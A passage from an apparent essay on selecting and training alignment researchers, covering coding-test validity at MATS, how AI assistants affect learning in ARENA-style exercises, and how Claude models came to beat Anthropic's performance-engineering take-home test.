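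Each fellow writes a research plan during the programme, and reviewers' scores for these plans offer a check on the mentors' ratings. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the two and finds correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts. The plan scores hardly predict publications either. The reviewers may be worse judges than the mentors, or a good plan may not lead to a good project. But if people who have read a fellow's research plan can barely predict the mentor's rating, it's not surprising that a 90-minute coding test can't.

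Other application data didn't predict ratings much better. For 7.0, the CodeSignal score, education and counts of relevant experience together explained 8% of the variation in ratings. With about five predictors and 57 fellows, random numbers would explain about 9% on average. The models for 8.0 and 9.0, which added reviewers' scores for things like research independence, explained 34% and 26%. With about nine predictors, random numbers would have explained 14% and 17%. Reviewers' scores therefore seem to help, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

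Publications are a less subjective outcome than mentors' impressions. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that models based on application data separated fellows who later published from those who didn't with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, and that a strong publication record at the time of application was the most consistent signal. But the models were tested on the same fellows used to fit them, so these AUCs overstate how well the models predict. Publications also depend on the project and on how long ago the fellow took part. Only 14% of the 9.0 cohort had published by May 2026, compared with 63% of the main 8.0 group.

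### How selection can hide a real relationship

Even with perfect ratings, looking only at admitted applicants can make a useful test appear useless. An applicant who codes badly usually needs some other strength to get in. The Autumn 2026 applicant who scored 435 out of 600 had apparently impressed the interviewers with an essay, and applicants with the same score and a dull essay were presumably rejected. Among those admitted, weak coders are therefore unusually good at other things, which can cancel out the advantage of coding well.

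Suppose that coding and research skill have a correlation of 0.3 among applicants, that both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, and that a programme admits the top 10% on the sum of the two. For two skills with equal variance, the correlation depends only on how much their sum and their difference vary:

correlation = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

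Among all applicants, the sum of the coding and research scores has a variance of 2.6 and their difference has a variance of 1.4, so the correlation between the scores is (2.6 − 1.4) / (2.6 + 1.4), or 0.3. Admitting only the top 10% on the sum leaves people with similarly high sums, which cuts its variance to about 0.44. The difference still has a variance of 1.4, since nobody selected on it. The correlation among those admitted is therefore (0.44 − 1.4) / (0.44 + 1.4), or about −0.52. Someone who saw only these people would conclude that good coders make bad researchers, although better coders tend to be better researchers in the whole pool.

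This is an extreme case, because selectors never see research skill perfectly. They judge it from essays, references and past papers. If this evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with research skill, and selectors give it the same weight as the coding score, the correlation between coding scores and research skill among those admitted is about −0.05.

That is close to the −0.09 in the MATS data, but selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. A programme that gave coding so much weight would have an admission AUC of about 0.90, and MATS's were between 0.70 and 0.78. An AUC of 0.73, roughly the average of the three cohorts, requires a correlation of only about 0.42 between coding scores and selectors' overall judgment of applicants. If that judgment has a correlation of 0.5 with research skill, selection reduces the correlation between coding scores and research skill from 0.3 among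 applicants to about 0.15 among fellows.

Imprecise ratings would reduce the correlation further. If mentors' ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the true quality of fellows' research, 0.15 falls to about 0.11. The range for the three cohorts combined stops at about 0.06, so a correlation of 0.3 among applicants looks slightly too high. A correlation of 0.2 among applicants would fall to about 0.02, which is easily within the range. If selectors' judgments have a correlation of 0.7 with research skill, instead of the 0.5 assumed here, even 0.3 among applicants is just about compatible with the range. A correlation of 0.5 among applicants is too high under either assumption, as it would still leave a correlation of about 0.25 with the ratings.

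These calculations rest on guesses about how well selectors and mentors judge people, but they indicate that CodeSignal scores were unlikely to be a strong predictor of research performance among all applicants, and may well have been a weak one. Coding skill could matter more than the scores suggest, since some applicants may have used a chatbot to get high scores. It might also matter only up to a point. If everyone MATS admits can write a working experiment, further skill may add little, while people who can't write one would do badly. MATS would then be right to use a coding test to exclude people, but not to rank the rest.

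The analysis's recommendation to drop CodeSignal or give it less weight is therefore reasonable, because applicants spend up to 90 minutes on a test that adds almost nothing to what selectors already know. This is a narrower reason than the correlations suggest. In Autumn 2026 MATS still set a coding test scored out of 600, but with an AI copilot and a task closer to alignment research. That change might make the test more predictive, but the data from earlier cohorts can't show whether it does.

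### Work samples in other occupations

Psychologists have studied selection tests for decades, mostly in ordinary jobs. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated the correlation between work samples and job performance at 0.33. That is well below the 0.54 in an influential review by Schmidt and Hunter (1998), but still places work samples among the better predictors. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, had the highest correlation at 0.42, and tests of general cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.31.

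Sackett and colleagues focused mainly on how researchers adjust for the selection effect. Since employers can measure job performance only for the people they hire, researchers often raise the observed correlation to estimate what it would be among all applicants. But in many studies, researchers test existing employees who were hired without the test. Selection has usually narrowed the range of scores much less in these groups, so a large correction exaggerates how well the test predicts performance. Sackett and colleagues advise against correcting these studies unless there is good evidence of how much the range has narrowed.

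Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that the range of scores can narrow substantially even when an employer hasn't used the test, because it may have hired on other qualities that correlate with high scores. Leaving out the correction would then make tests look worse than they are. Sackett and colleagues defended their advice in response. The dispute affects the size of the correlations more than whether work samples are useful, since the correlation is positive even without the correction.

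At MATS, the uncorrected correlation is slightly negative (−0.09), and selectors could see the test scores. The simplest standard correction wouldn't help, because it assumes that people were admitted on the test score alone and scales up whatever correlation remains, which would make this one more negative. A proper correction would have to include everything else that selectors considered, much of which is in essays and interviews that are hard to quantify.

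The figure of 0.33 for work samples is a sensible starting point for estimating how well a good test would predict research performance, but the Industry Coding Assessment samples a different job, one more like building a small piece of business software. An alignment researcher has to decide what to measure, write an experiment that measures it and notice when the result makes no sense. A test built around those tasks, such as the leaky-script exercise described earlier, might come closer to 0.33.

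In the older studies, people also worked without AI in both the test and the job, whereas alignment fellows can now use assistants in their research. This could weaken the link between unaided skill and performance, if agents make up for weak coding, or strengthen it, if good programmers get more out of agents. The MATS correlations don't fall steadily from 7.0 to 9.0, which they might if better assistants were making unaided skill irrelevant. But the ranges are so wide that a real decline could easily go undetected.

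### The missing comparison

No programme appears to have tested the same people with and without an AI assistant and then followed them through their research. Without that comparison, organisations cannot tell which score better predicts research performance, which they need to know when deciding whether to ban or allow assistants.

MATS could run such a study without changing its admissions process. In the first week, every new empirical fellow would complete two short research-coding tasks of similar difficulty under supervision, one unaided and one with a good coding agent. Half would work unaided first, and staff would randomly choose which task each fellow did unaided, so that neither practice nor an easier task favoured one condition. Fellows would have little reason to cheat, because they would already have their places and mentors wouldn't see their scores. At the end of the programme,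 mentors would rate the fellows as usual, and two outside researchers who hadn't seen the scores would judge each fellow's research output.

Suppose the unaided scores have a correlation of 0.2 with later performance, the assisted scores 0.4, and the two sets of scores 0.5 with each other. Data on about 175 fellows, which MATS could collect in two rounds, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two correlations. A smaller difference would take longer to detect. The study should also check whether using both scores predicts performance better than using the assisted score alone. If it does, a programme has a reason to give both tests, even if the assisted score is the better predictor.

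Testing only fellows would still leave out everyone MATS had rejected. To learn about some of them, MATS could fill some places by lottery from a list of borderline applicants, such as the roughly 63 people it waitlisted in summer 2026. If it drew even ten people a round, without regard to coding scores, it would gradually learn how people with low scores do in the programme.

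## Whether using assistants while learning reduces what people learn

ARENA used to advise people to do its exercises without GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type. Its founder, Callum McDougall, changed this advice in late February 2026. In *New ARENA material*, he leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to "speed through this material faster" and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

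If assistants reduce what people learn, trainees who follow the new advice may understand less of the course even though they finish more of it. Researchers have run experiments on how assistants affect learning with programmers and school students, but apparently not with people learning alignment research.

### How ARENA teaches

ARENA trainees work in pairs on exercises that each isolate one small concept. On one day they build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. Later exercises are more open-ended, and in the final week trainees replicate a research paper or run a small project of their own.

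McDougall originally avoided Copilot because he thought people needed to know exactly which matrices a model multiplies when it computes attention. He thinks some of this still holds. He also thinks his exercises teach things that people wouldn't get from a research paper and a coding agent, including how such research can fail. In one exercise, trainees get a failed attempt to steer a model's behaviour and must explain what went wrong.

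His advice is for anyone who studies the material, and it is unclear whether trainees on the London course follow it. The course website now has a sidebar where people can ask a language model about the exercises.

Every exercise comes with a solution, so trainees could avoid the work long before they had chatbots. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* recommends opening the solution to an important exercise only when stuck, taking the one missing piece of information, and finishing the exercise alone. A chatbot can make this easier by supplying that piece without showing the rest of the solution.

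### Why ARENA's surveys can't settle the question

The 26 people who completed ARENA's eighth round rated their confidence in PyTorch at 4.3 out of 10 on average before the programme and 7.0 after it. Their average confidence in building a simple language model from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 people gave themselves a 10. One participant told ARENA that the GPT-2 day felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours".

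These gains don't show how a rule on assistants affects learning, because there is no comparison group. Under a different rule, the same people might have reached 6.5 or 7.5.

It is hard to tell whether McDougall's change of advice between the seventh and eighth rounds affected learning. Participants' confidence in PyTorch rose by 2.5 points in the seventh round and 2.7 in the eighth, but those in the eighth started lower and so had more room to improve. The eighth round also had more academics and fewer software engineers, and some of its material was new. ARENA doesn't report how many people used an assistant in either round.

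People may also change what they mean by a 7. A trainee who discovers how much there is to PyTorch might rate themselves lower even after learning a lot. When ARENA asked participants in the seventh round how accurate their first ratings had been, roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. ARENA's reports on the two rounds quote dozens of participants' comments about teachers, partners and lunches, but none about doing the exercises with AI.

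### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ARENA's exercises. It comes from Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a fellow. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None had used Trio before, but all had more than a year's experience of Python and used it at least weekly.

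Half of them could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that saw their code and could write a complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. In the first task, both groups wrote a timer that prints every second while other functions run. In the second, they retrieved records and handled missing ones. They had 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

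The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the hand-coders about 65%. Anthropic also gives 67% for the hand-coders, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which fits 65% better. If you picked one person at random from each group, the hand-coder would have the higher score about 70% of the time. The gap was largest on the debugging questions.

The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group coding by hand about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 people coding by hand ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

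With so few people, the true gap on the quiz could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The hand-coders may also have started slightly ahead, since six of them got full marks on a short test of related knowledge beforehand, compared with only three of the AI group. But a pilot with 20 people found a larger gap, and Anthropic, which sells an AI assistant, had no commercial reason to want this result. The hand-coders also rated their own learning higher, so self-ratings can be informative when there are two groups to compare.

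Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
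| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the hand-coders. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These 24 people chose how to use the assistant, and the better programmers may have asked better questions. Anthropic doesn't claim that their choices caused the differences, so the scores don't show that an assistant does no harm to people who use it well.

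As a rough calculation, if the hand-coders' scores were normally distributed, the better half of them would have averaged about 82%. If the 12 careful users were the better half of the AI group, they scored about 12 percentage points lower than they would have without the assistant. If they were no better than average, the assistant did them no harm. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between.

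### School students with a chatbot or a tutor

Bastani and colleagues compared an open chatbot with a restricted one. They circulated their experiment in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised maths. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used traditional resources such as the textbook. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, and all the students later took an exam without any help.

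| Group | Practice score compared with control | Unaided exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that "I wasn't expecting AI to harm student learning".

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were learning much more than the control group. A bootcamp could easily make the same mistake if it judged a rule on assistants by how many exercises trainees finished.

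GPT Tutor prevented the loss, but the experiment did not detect any improvement in its users' exam results over those of students with a textbook. This is a good reason to restrict a chatbot that students would use anyway, but a weaker reason to introduce one.

Anthropic also reports a 17% lower score, but the two figures aren't comparable because Bastani and colleagues give the loss as a fraction of the control group's score. If that group had averaged 40%, for example, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 33%. Measured the same way, the programmers in Anthropic's study who used AI scored almost a quarter lower than those who coded by hand.

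### Other evidence

Some experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This result doesn't conflict with the Turkish one, because a hint still leaves the learner some work to do.

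*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) similarly concludes that an AI mentor could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it refused to supply answers and asked about strategy instead. However, students can acquire that study habit without learning more of the subject.

Shen and Tamkin cite two earlier experiments with office workers. In one, people did better on writing tasks with AI but no better on later tasks without it. In the other, consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. Doing the work with AI hadn't taught them to do it alone, though they hadn't necessarily learned less than they would have otherwise.

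*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI assistance can improve people's immediate work but leave their later unaided ability the same or worse, depending heavily on how they interact with the AI. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already reducing learning on a large scale.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference in effect between ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, or between longer and shorter courses. It suggests that the students' tasks rarely needed the better model, so it is weak evidence about agents that write and run whole experiments.

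Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the contests selecting people who used AI alongside their own practice over those who used it as a replacement. But the programmers chose how to use AI, so ambition may explain both why some practised properly and why they did well.

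### Why getting stuck can help

Trio requires the programmer to pass it a function, which it will run later. Beginners often call the function themselves and pass its result instead, and the program stops with an error. To fix this, they have to work out the difference between a function and the result of calling it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested concepts like this one.

The typical hand-coder ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical person with AI. If an assistant writes a line correctly, the learner doesn't see the error and has no reason to think about the concept behind it. Shen and Tamkin believe this is the main reason the hand-coders learned more, which would also explain why the gap was largest on the debugging questions. They didn't test this directly, for example by giving some people an assistant that left the Trio errors for them to fix.

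Effort also helps people remember. Someone who tries to recall how a function works will usually find it easier to recall next time, even if the first attempt was slow. Looking up the answer is faster but gives them less practice at remembering it.

But plenty of effort doesn't help people learn. The most common errors in the experiment were mistyped names, and a learner loses almost nothing when an assistant corrects those. Typing out the assistant's code doesn't seem to help either. Nine people pasted it and nine typed it by hand, and their quiz scores didn't differ notably. So a bootcamp that lets trainees read an AI's solution but makes them retype it is probably wasting their time.

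A good tutor leaves learners the effort that teaches them something. In the attention exercise, the trainee removed the later words too late, so the remaining weight was one third. An ordinary assistant would move the line of code to the right place. A tutor could instead ask the trainee to add up the weights for the first word and say what the total should be. The trainee would see one third instead of one and still have to find out why.

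### A fundamentals week

ARENA's optional first week covers PyTorch, basic neural networks and backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a network's weights. Trainees take it to learn these things, so finishing the exercises faster is worth little if they understand less. They should write their own solutions to the important exercises and use an assistant only for explanations, hints and software problems.

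McDougall's advice lets people choose which exercises to complete. That suits an experienced researcher who wants one new technique, but a beginner may not know which exercises are important. A Northeastern University course on building software with language models avoids this problem by marking the parts of each assignment where students may have a model write code. Students turn Copilot off for the rest. ARENA already rates its exercises by importance, so it could easily add a similar mark.

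Some commercial assistants have a learning mode, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but trainees can switch it off when they get tired. Working in pairs may help, since both partners would have to agree to switch it off. A pair can also call a teaching assistant, whereas nobody in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had human help. An AI tutor may therefore help less at ARENA than it would someone studying alone.

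ARENA could test its rule in one round. Each pair would do half of the week's important exercises by hand and half with any assistant they liked. Staff would choose at random which half was which. On Friday, everyone would take an unaided quiz on both halves. Comparing each person's two scores would make differences in talent matter much less. If those scores had a correlation of 0.5, a round of 26 people would have a 70% to 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. The lower figure applies if partners always get similar results.

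### A 30-hour sprint

BlueDot's advice to let AI write all the code is easier to defend, because sprint participants are mainly practising how to choose and interpret experiments. Someone who uses a library for only one project also loses little by not learning it.

Participants could still learn something from the code without spending much more time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who asked questions about finished code took four and a half minutes (about 23%) longer than those who had the assistant write everything, and scored 86% instead of 39%. That increase would add less than an hour and a half to a sprint with six hours of AI-assisted coding. A result from two people is almost no evidence, but participants ought to understand their own experiment anyway.

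Programme participants should be more careful about asking an assistant to fix one error after another. The four people who did this in the experiment were the slowest and learned the least. They may already have been struggling, but a participant who has pasted in a fifth error message should probably stop and ask how the code is supposed to work.

### A 12-week fellowship

A 12-week MATS fellowship is about 480 hours at 40 hours a week. Fellows are there to produce research, so a general ban on assistants would make little sense, but they also have enough time to learn a method properly and benefit from it.

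Suppose a new kind of experiment takes six hours to code by hand and one hour with an agent. Coding the first one by hand takes five more hours, about 1% of the fellowship but 17% of a 30-hour sprint. The fellow may then run 20 variations over the following weeks and can leave those to the agent. The extra time seems well worth it for a method that is central to the project, but not for one that the fellow will use once.

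Fellows may intend to learn but gradually delegate more of their work. Within 35 minutes, four of the programmers went from asking the assistant questions to having it write everything for the second task, and they hardly learned that task's concepts. A fellow with a paper deadline has more reason to delegate, and has 12 weeks in which to do it. Mentors could notice this early by occasionally asking fellows to explain, without an assistant, how their latest experiment works.

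### How far the results carry over

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz soon after a task that took about 24 minutes on average, so we don't know what people would have remembered a month later. The gap might shrink, because anyone who used Trio every day would run into its errors eventually, or it might grow if people who never learned to debug kept asking the assistant. The Turkish experiment covered more material and also found a loss, but it didn't track students into later years.

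The programmers also had little reason to learn. They earned a flat $150 and probably had no further use for Trio. Some of those with AI said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. ARENA's trainees have given up a month to learn this material, so more of them may use an assistant carefully. But they have more exercises than they can finish, and several people in the eighth round got through only about half of the interpretability week.

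The assistants have changed even more. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since people need to think less about what to ask. That seems likely when someone delegates a whole exercise. Beginners who let an agent write their core exercises will probably learn less, but too much has changed to treat the 15-point gap as a forecast for ARENA in 2027.

### Whether researchers still need the lost skill

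Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because people can easily correct syntax with AI or a web search. Coding agents have since become good at finding ordinary bugs too. Losing only the ability to find a misplaced function call in Trio may not matter much for a trainee's research.

A loss of learning matters more if the same practice also teaches people to judge results. Choudhuri surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) and concluded that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the missing judgment. About 37% described doing work they couldn't do before. These developers have gained from AI, but they are also working where they have the least experience judging results. The survey doesn't show how good their judgment was.

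LASR Labs reports that hiring managers at AI safety organisations name research taste as one of the most important skills. No experiment seems to have measured whether using assistants helps or harms research taste. A trainee who delegates the code to an assistant may see many more experiments succeed and fail, which should improve their taste, but they may also miss mistakes like the leaky split in the lie-detection experiment.

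The experiments mostly measure skills that agents now have, so they are a weak test of the argument for practising by hand, which depends on skills that agents still lack. ARENA's exercise on the failed steering attempt would be a better test than another PyTorch quiz. ARENA could ask trainees who had built their models by hand and trainees who had used agents to explain the failure without AI, then compare the two groups.

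## What a test measures when the model alone can pass it

Anthropic has twice had to replace one of its hiring tests because its own model, Claude, became too good at it. The test is a take-home for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on the chips that train and serve them. Anthropic generally asks candidates not to use AI on take-homes, but it explicitly allows AI on this one. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) explains what went wrong each time. No alignment organisation seems to have published such a detailed history of a test, so this one is useful here even though performance engineering isn't alignment research.

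### A test on an imaginary chip

In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and had too few performance engineers. Hume asked people on Twitter to email, and more promising people replied than the company could interview. He spent two weeks designing a four-hour take-home test to choose among them.

Candidates receive a working but slow program for an accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need. Hume invented the chip and simulated it in Python. The program moves a batch of inputs down a branching tree. Candidates rewrite it to lower their score, which is the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's clock) the program takes to finish.

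The starting program does one thing at a time, though the chip can do several at once. Suppose, to simplify, that a program has to load, multiply and store 800 numbers. At one operation per cycle, this takes 2,400 cycles. If one instruction can handle eight numbers, it takes 300. If the chip can also load one group of eight while it multiplies the previous group and stores the one before that, it takes 102. In the real test, some steps need the results of earlier ones, so candidates have to work out what can overlap.

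Hume made the problem deep enough that even strong candidates wouldn't finish, which kept the scores spread out. He allowed AI because candidates would have it on the job. He also expected them to need their own skills, since long problems are harder for models to complete than short ones.

About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineers. Hume calls it predictive. His main example is the top scorer in the first batch, who soon found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with thin résumés but good scores. But Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and nobody knows how the people Anthropic turned down would have done.

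### How Claude beat the first two versions

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost all of them within the four hours. The test could still identify the few people who were better than the model.

To make a second version, Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and had candidates start there. According to documentation on Mintlify, the original starting program took 147,734 cycles and the new one took 18,532, so candidates now began with code that was already about eight times faster. Hume added features to the chip and removed the multicore part of the problem, which Claude had already solved. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, because candidates took weeks to find four free hours. The new version depended more on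 clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code.

The test lasted several months. Hume then watched an early copy of Opus 4.5 reach the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there because it concluded, as most people do, that the chip couldn't fetch data any faster. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a trick that got round the limit. By the end of the two hours it had matched the best human score, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

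The model had some help in that session, because Hume knew a better solution existed and said so. But Opus 4.5 did even better in Anthropic's harness, software that lets a model use much more computation on a problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* says that within two hours the model beat every previous candidate, using a method that makes several attempts and selects from them.

Anthropic published the old test in January 2026 for anyone to try without a time limit. The test's instructions (Anthropic, 2026) list results for Anthropic's own models. The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a community leaderboard for the test, and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* adds results for later models.

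| Who or what | Conditions | Cycles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program in the second version | | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours, no further human input | 1,990 |
| Best person within the time limit | 2 hours, with heavy use of Claude 4 | about 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 |
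| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours, no further human input | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours, no further human input | 999 |

Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs. Models released after January may also have seen other people's solutions in their training data. Even so, 999 cycles is a very large improvement in well under a year. Anthropic keeps the best human result secret and says only that it was substantially better than its models' scores, so it's unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten that result.

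The table also gives a rough idea of how much a skilled person could once add to a model's work. The best candidate, working with Claude 4 for two hours, produced a solution that needed 17% fewer cycles than the one Opus 4 produced alone after many hours. A typical candidate surely added less. By November 2025, a newer model had matched the best candidate's score with one hint.

### Scores bunch at the model's level

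Suppose Lena, Marco, Nina and Omar would score 40, 60, 80 and 95 on a test without AI. The rules allow delegation, so each of them can submit the better of their own work and the model's.

| | Lena | Marco | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Delegation to a model that scores 75 | 75 | 75 | 80 | 95 |
| Delegation to a model that scores 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| The same model, with skilled steering | 95 | 103 | 97 | 99 |

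With the weaker model, the assessor can no longer tell Lena from Marco but can still pick the best two. That might be enough for a programme with few places. Anthropic was in roughly this position in May 2025, when its test still distinguished the strongest candidates. But if the pass mark is 70, everyone now passes.

With the stronger model, all four applicants tie, and the score contains no information about them. An assessor who doesn't know this may wrongly conclude from the scores that the applicants are all good.

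Scores differ again if some people can get more out of the model than it achieves alone. In the last row, steering the model adds nothing for Lena, eight points for Marco, two for Nina and four for Omar. Marco, who was third without AI, now comes first, which is the right result if the job consists of directing agents.

But the test needs room above the model's score. If the top mark is 100, Marco gets 100 and his lead over Omar shrinks from four points to one. The differences also have to be large compared with luck, since the same agent won't do equally well every time. If there is no top mark and luck gives each score a standard deviation of three points, Omar will beat Marco about 17% of the time and Nina will beat Omar about 32%. On the unaided test the gaps were 15 to 20 points, so the same amount of luck would almost never have changed the order.

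An applicant's choice of model can matter more than how they steer it. On Anthropic's old test, an applicant who delegated everything to Fable 5 might submit code that runs in 999 cycles after four hours, while one who delegated everything to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, might submit code that takes 1,990 cycles after three hours.

### Why Hume rejected a ban and a higher bar

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce. He also felt that, because people still do important work on his team with AI available, they should be able to distinguish themselves in a test that allows it. He didn't want to concede that people have an advantage only on tasks longer than a few hours.

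That reason holds only to the extent that the test resembles the work. People may be valuable on the team because they have spent months learning its systems, and a candidate can't gain that understanding during a two-hour test.

Anthropic normally keeps AI out of live interviews, so it can keep using questions that Claude can answer. In 2023, Hume designed a live question that depended more on problem solving than on knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no more resistant to AI.

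Other colleagues wanted to let candidates use AI and pass only those who did substantially better than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could do alone. Hume objected that Claude works too fast. People usually spend half of the two hours reading the problem, so a candidate trying to steer Claude would always learn what it had done after it had moved on, and the best strategy might be just to watch.

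A bar like this also rewards people for running the agent repeatedly. Candidates can see their own cycle counts, so they can keep the best of several attempts. Suppose the model's scores are normally distributed, and the bar is two standard deviations better than its average. One run has a 2.3% chance of clearing the bar. Someone who runs ten agents at once and submits the best result has a 21% chance, without understanding any of the solutions.

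The passing score has to change with every new model, too. When Anthropic published the old test, it invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to get in touch about a job. Yi reports in *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 1,347 cycles with roughly five short sentences of human input. Much of the human work was restarting the agent when it stopped too early. Anthropic had at least warned that new models might change what impressed it.

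Someone with no background can also attempt such a test by prompting a chatbot. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes opening the problem with "no idea what is going on here" and deciding to prompt a chatbot because the instructions implied that language models could solve it.

### A familiar problem and an unfamiliar one

For a third version, Hume first tried one of the trickiest problems from his own work. The task was to transpose a table of numbers, turning its columns into rows, on a chip whose memory has several banks.

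In a simplified example of the difficulty, memory has four banks, each of which can deliver one number per cycle. It holds a table of four rows and four columns, with each column in its own bank. The chip can read a row in one cycle because each number comes from a different bank, but reading a column takes four cycles because all its numbers come from the same bank. Engineers call this a bank conflict. One solution is to shift each row one bank further along than the row above. Every row and column then has exactly one number in each bank, so the chip can read either in one cycle.

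Opus 4.5 first avoided transposing the data by rewriting the whole program to work on the transposed layout. Hume hadn't thought of this, and it wouldn't have worked in the real case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then got stuck, and Hume nearly adopted the test. As a last check, he gave Claude a larger thinking budget, and it solved the problem.

Hume's explanation is that engineers on many platforms have struggled with bank conflicts and written about them. He had worked out his solution from first principles, but Claude could draw on other people's solutions. So a problem that is very hard for a person can still be a bad choice for a test if enough people have solved it before.

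He then looked for something stranger and took inspiration from Zachtronics games, in which players write programs for very limited machines. In *Shenzhen I/O*, for example, each chip holds about ten instructions and can store only one or two numbers. The new take-home is a set of puzzles with a tiny instruction set, and candidates try to solve each with as few instructions as possible.

These limits call for tricks that ordinary programmers don't need. Suppose a program has to turn a light on at one press of a button and off at the next, but has no memory left to record whether the light is on. It can use one section of code to wait for a press while the light is on and another while it is off, so its position in the code records the state of the light. Few people write programs like this, so a model has had fewer examples to learn from.

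Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried, which he considered medium-hard. He wrote more puzzles and checked that colleagues who had spent less time on them than he had could still beat the model. He deliberately left out debugging tools. Candidates can add a few print statements or have an AI model build a proper debugger in minutes, and the test partly measures this choice.

In January 2026 Hume was "reasonably happy" with the result. Scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of his most capable colleagues did better than any candidate so far. This evidence is early, includes no figures, and concerns past work rather than later performance. He also expected luck to matter less because the test contains more independent problems. For example, if luck typically moves the score on one puzzle by 12 points, it typically moves the average of nine by four.

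### Realism or separation

Hume regrets losing the realism of the original test but thinks it "may be a luxury we no longer have". Claude now does the parts of the job that would fit into a two-hour test, and his engineers spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that those systems are correct and simplifying Claude's code. He knows of no objective way to test this work without a lot of time or shared background.

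An organisation may therefore have to choose between a task that resembles the job and a task that separates the candidates. It needs some of both, because a score forecasts performance only if it reflects a skill and the skill matters in the job. If everything else that affects the score, such as luck, is unrelated to performance, then:

correlation of score with performance = (correlation of score with skill) × (correlation of skill with performance)

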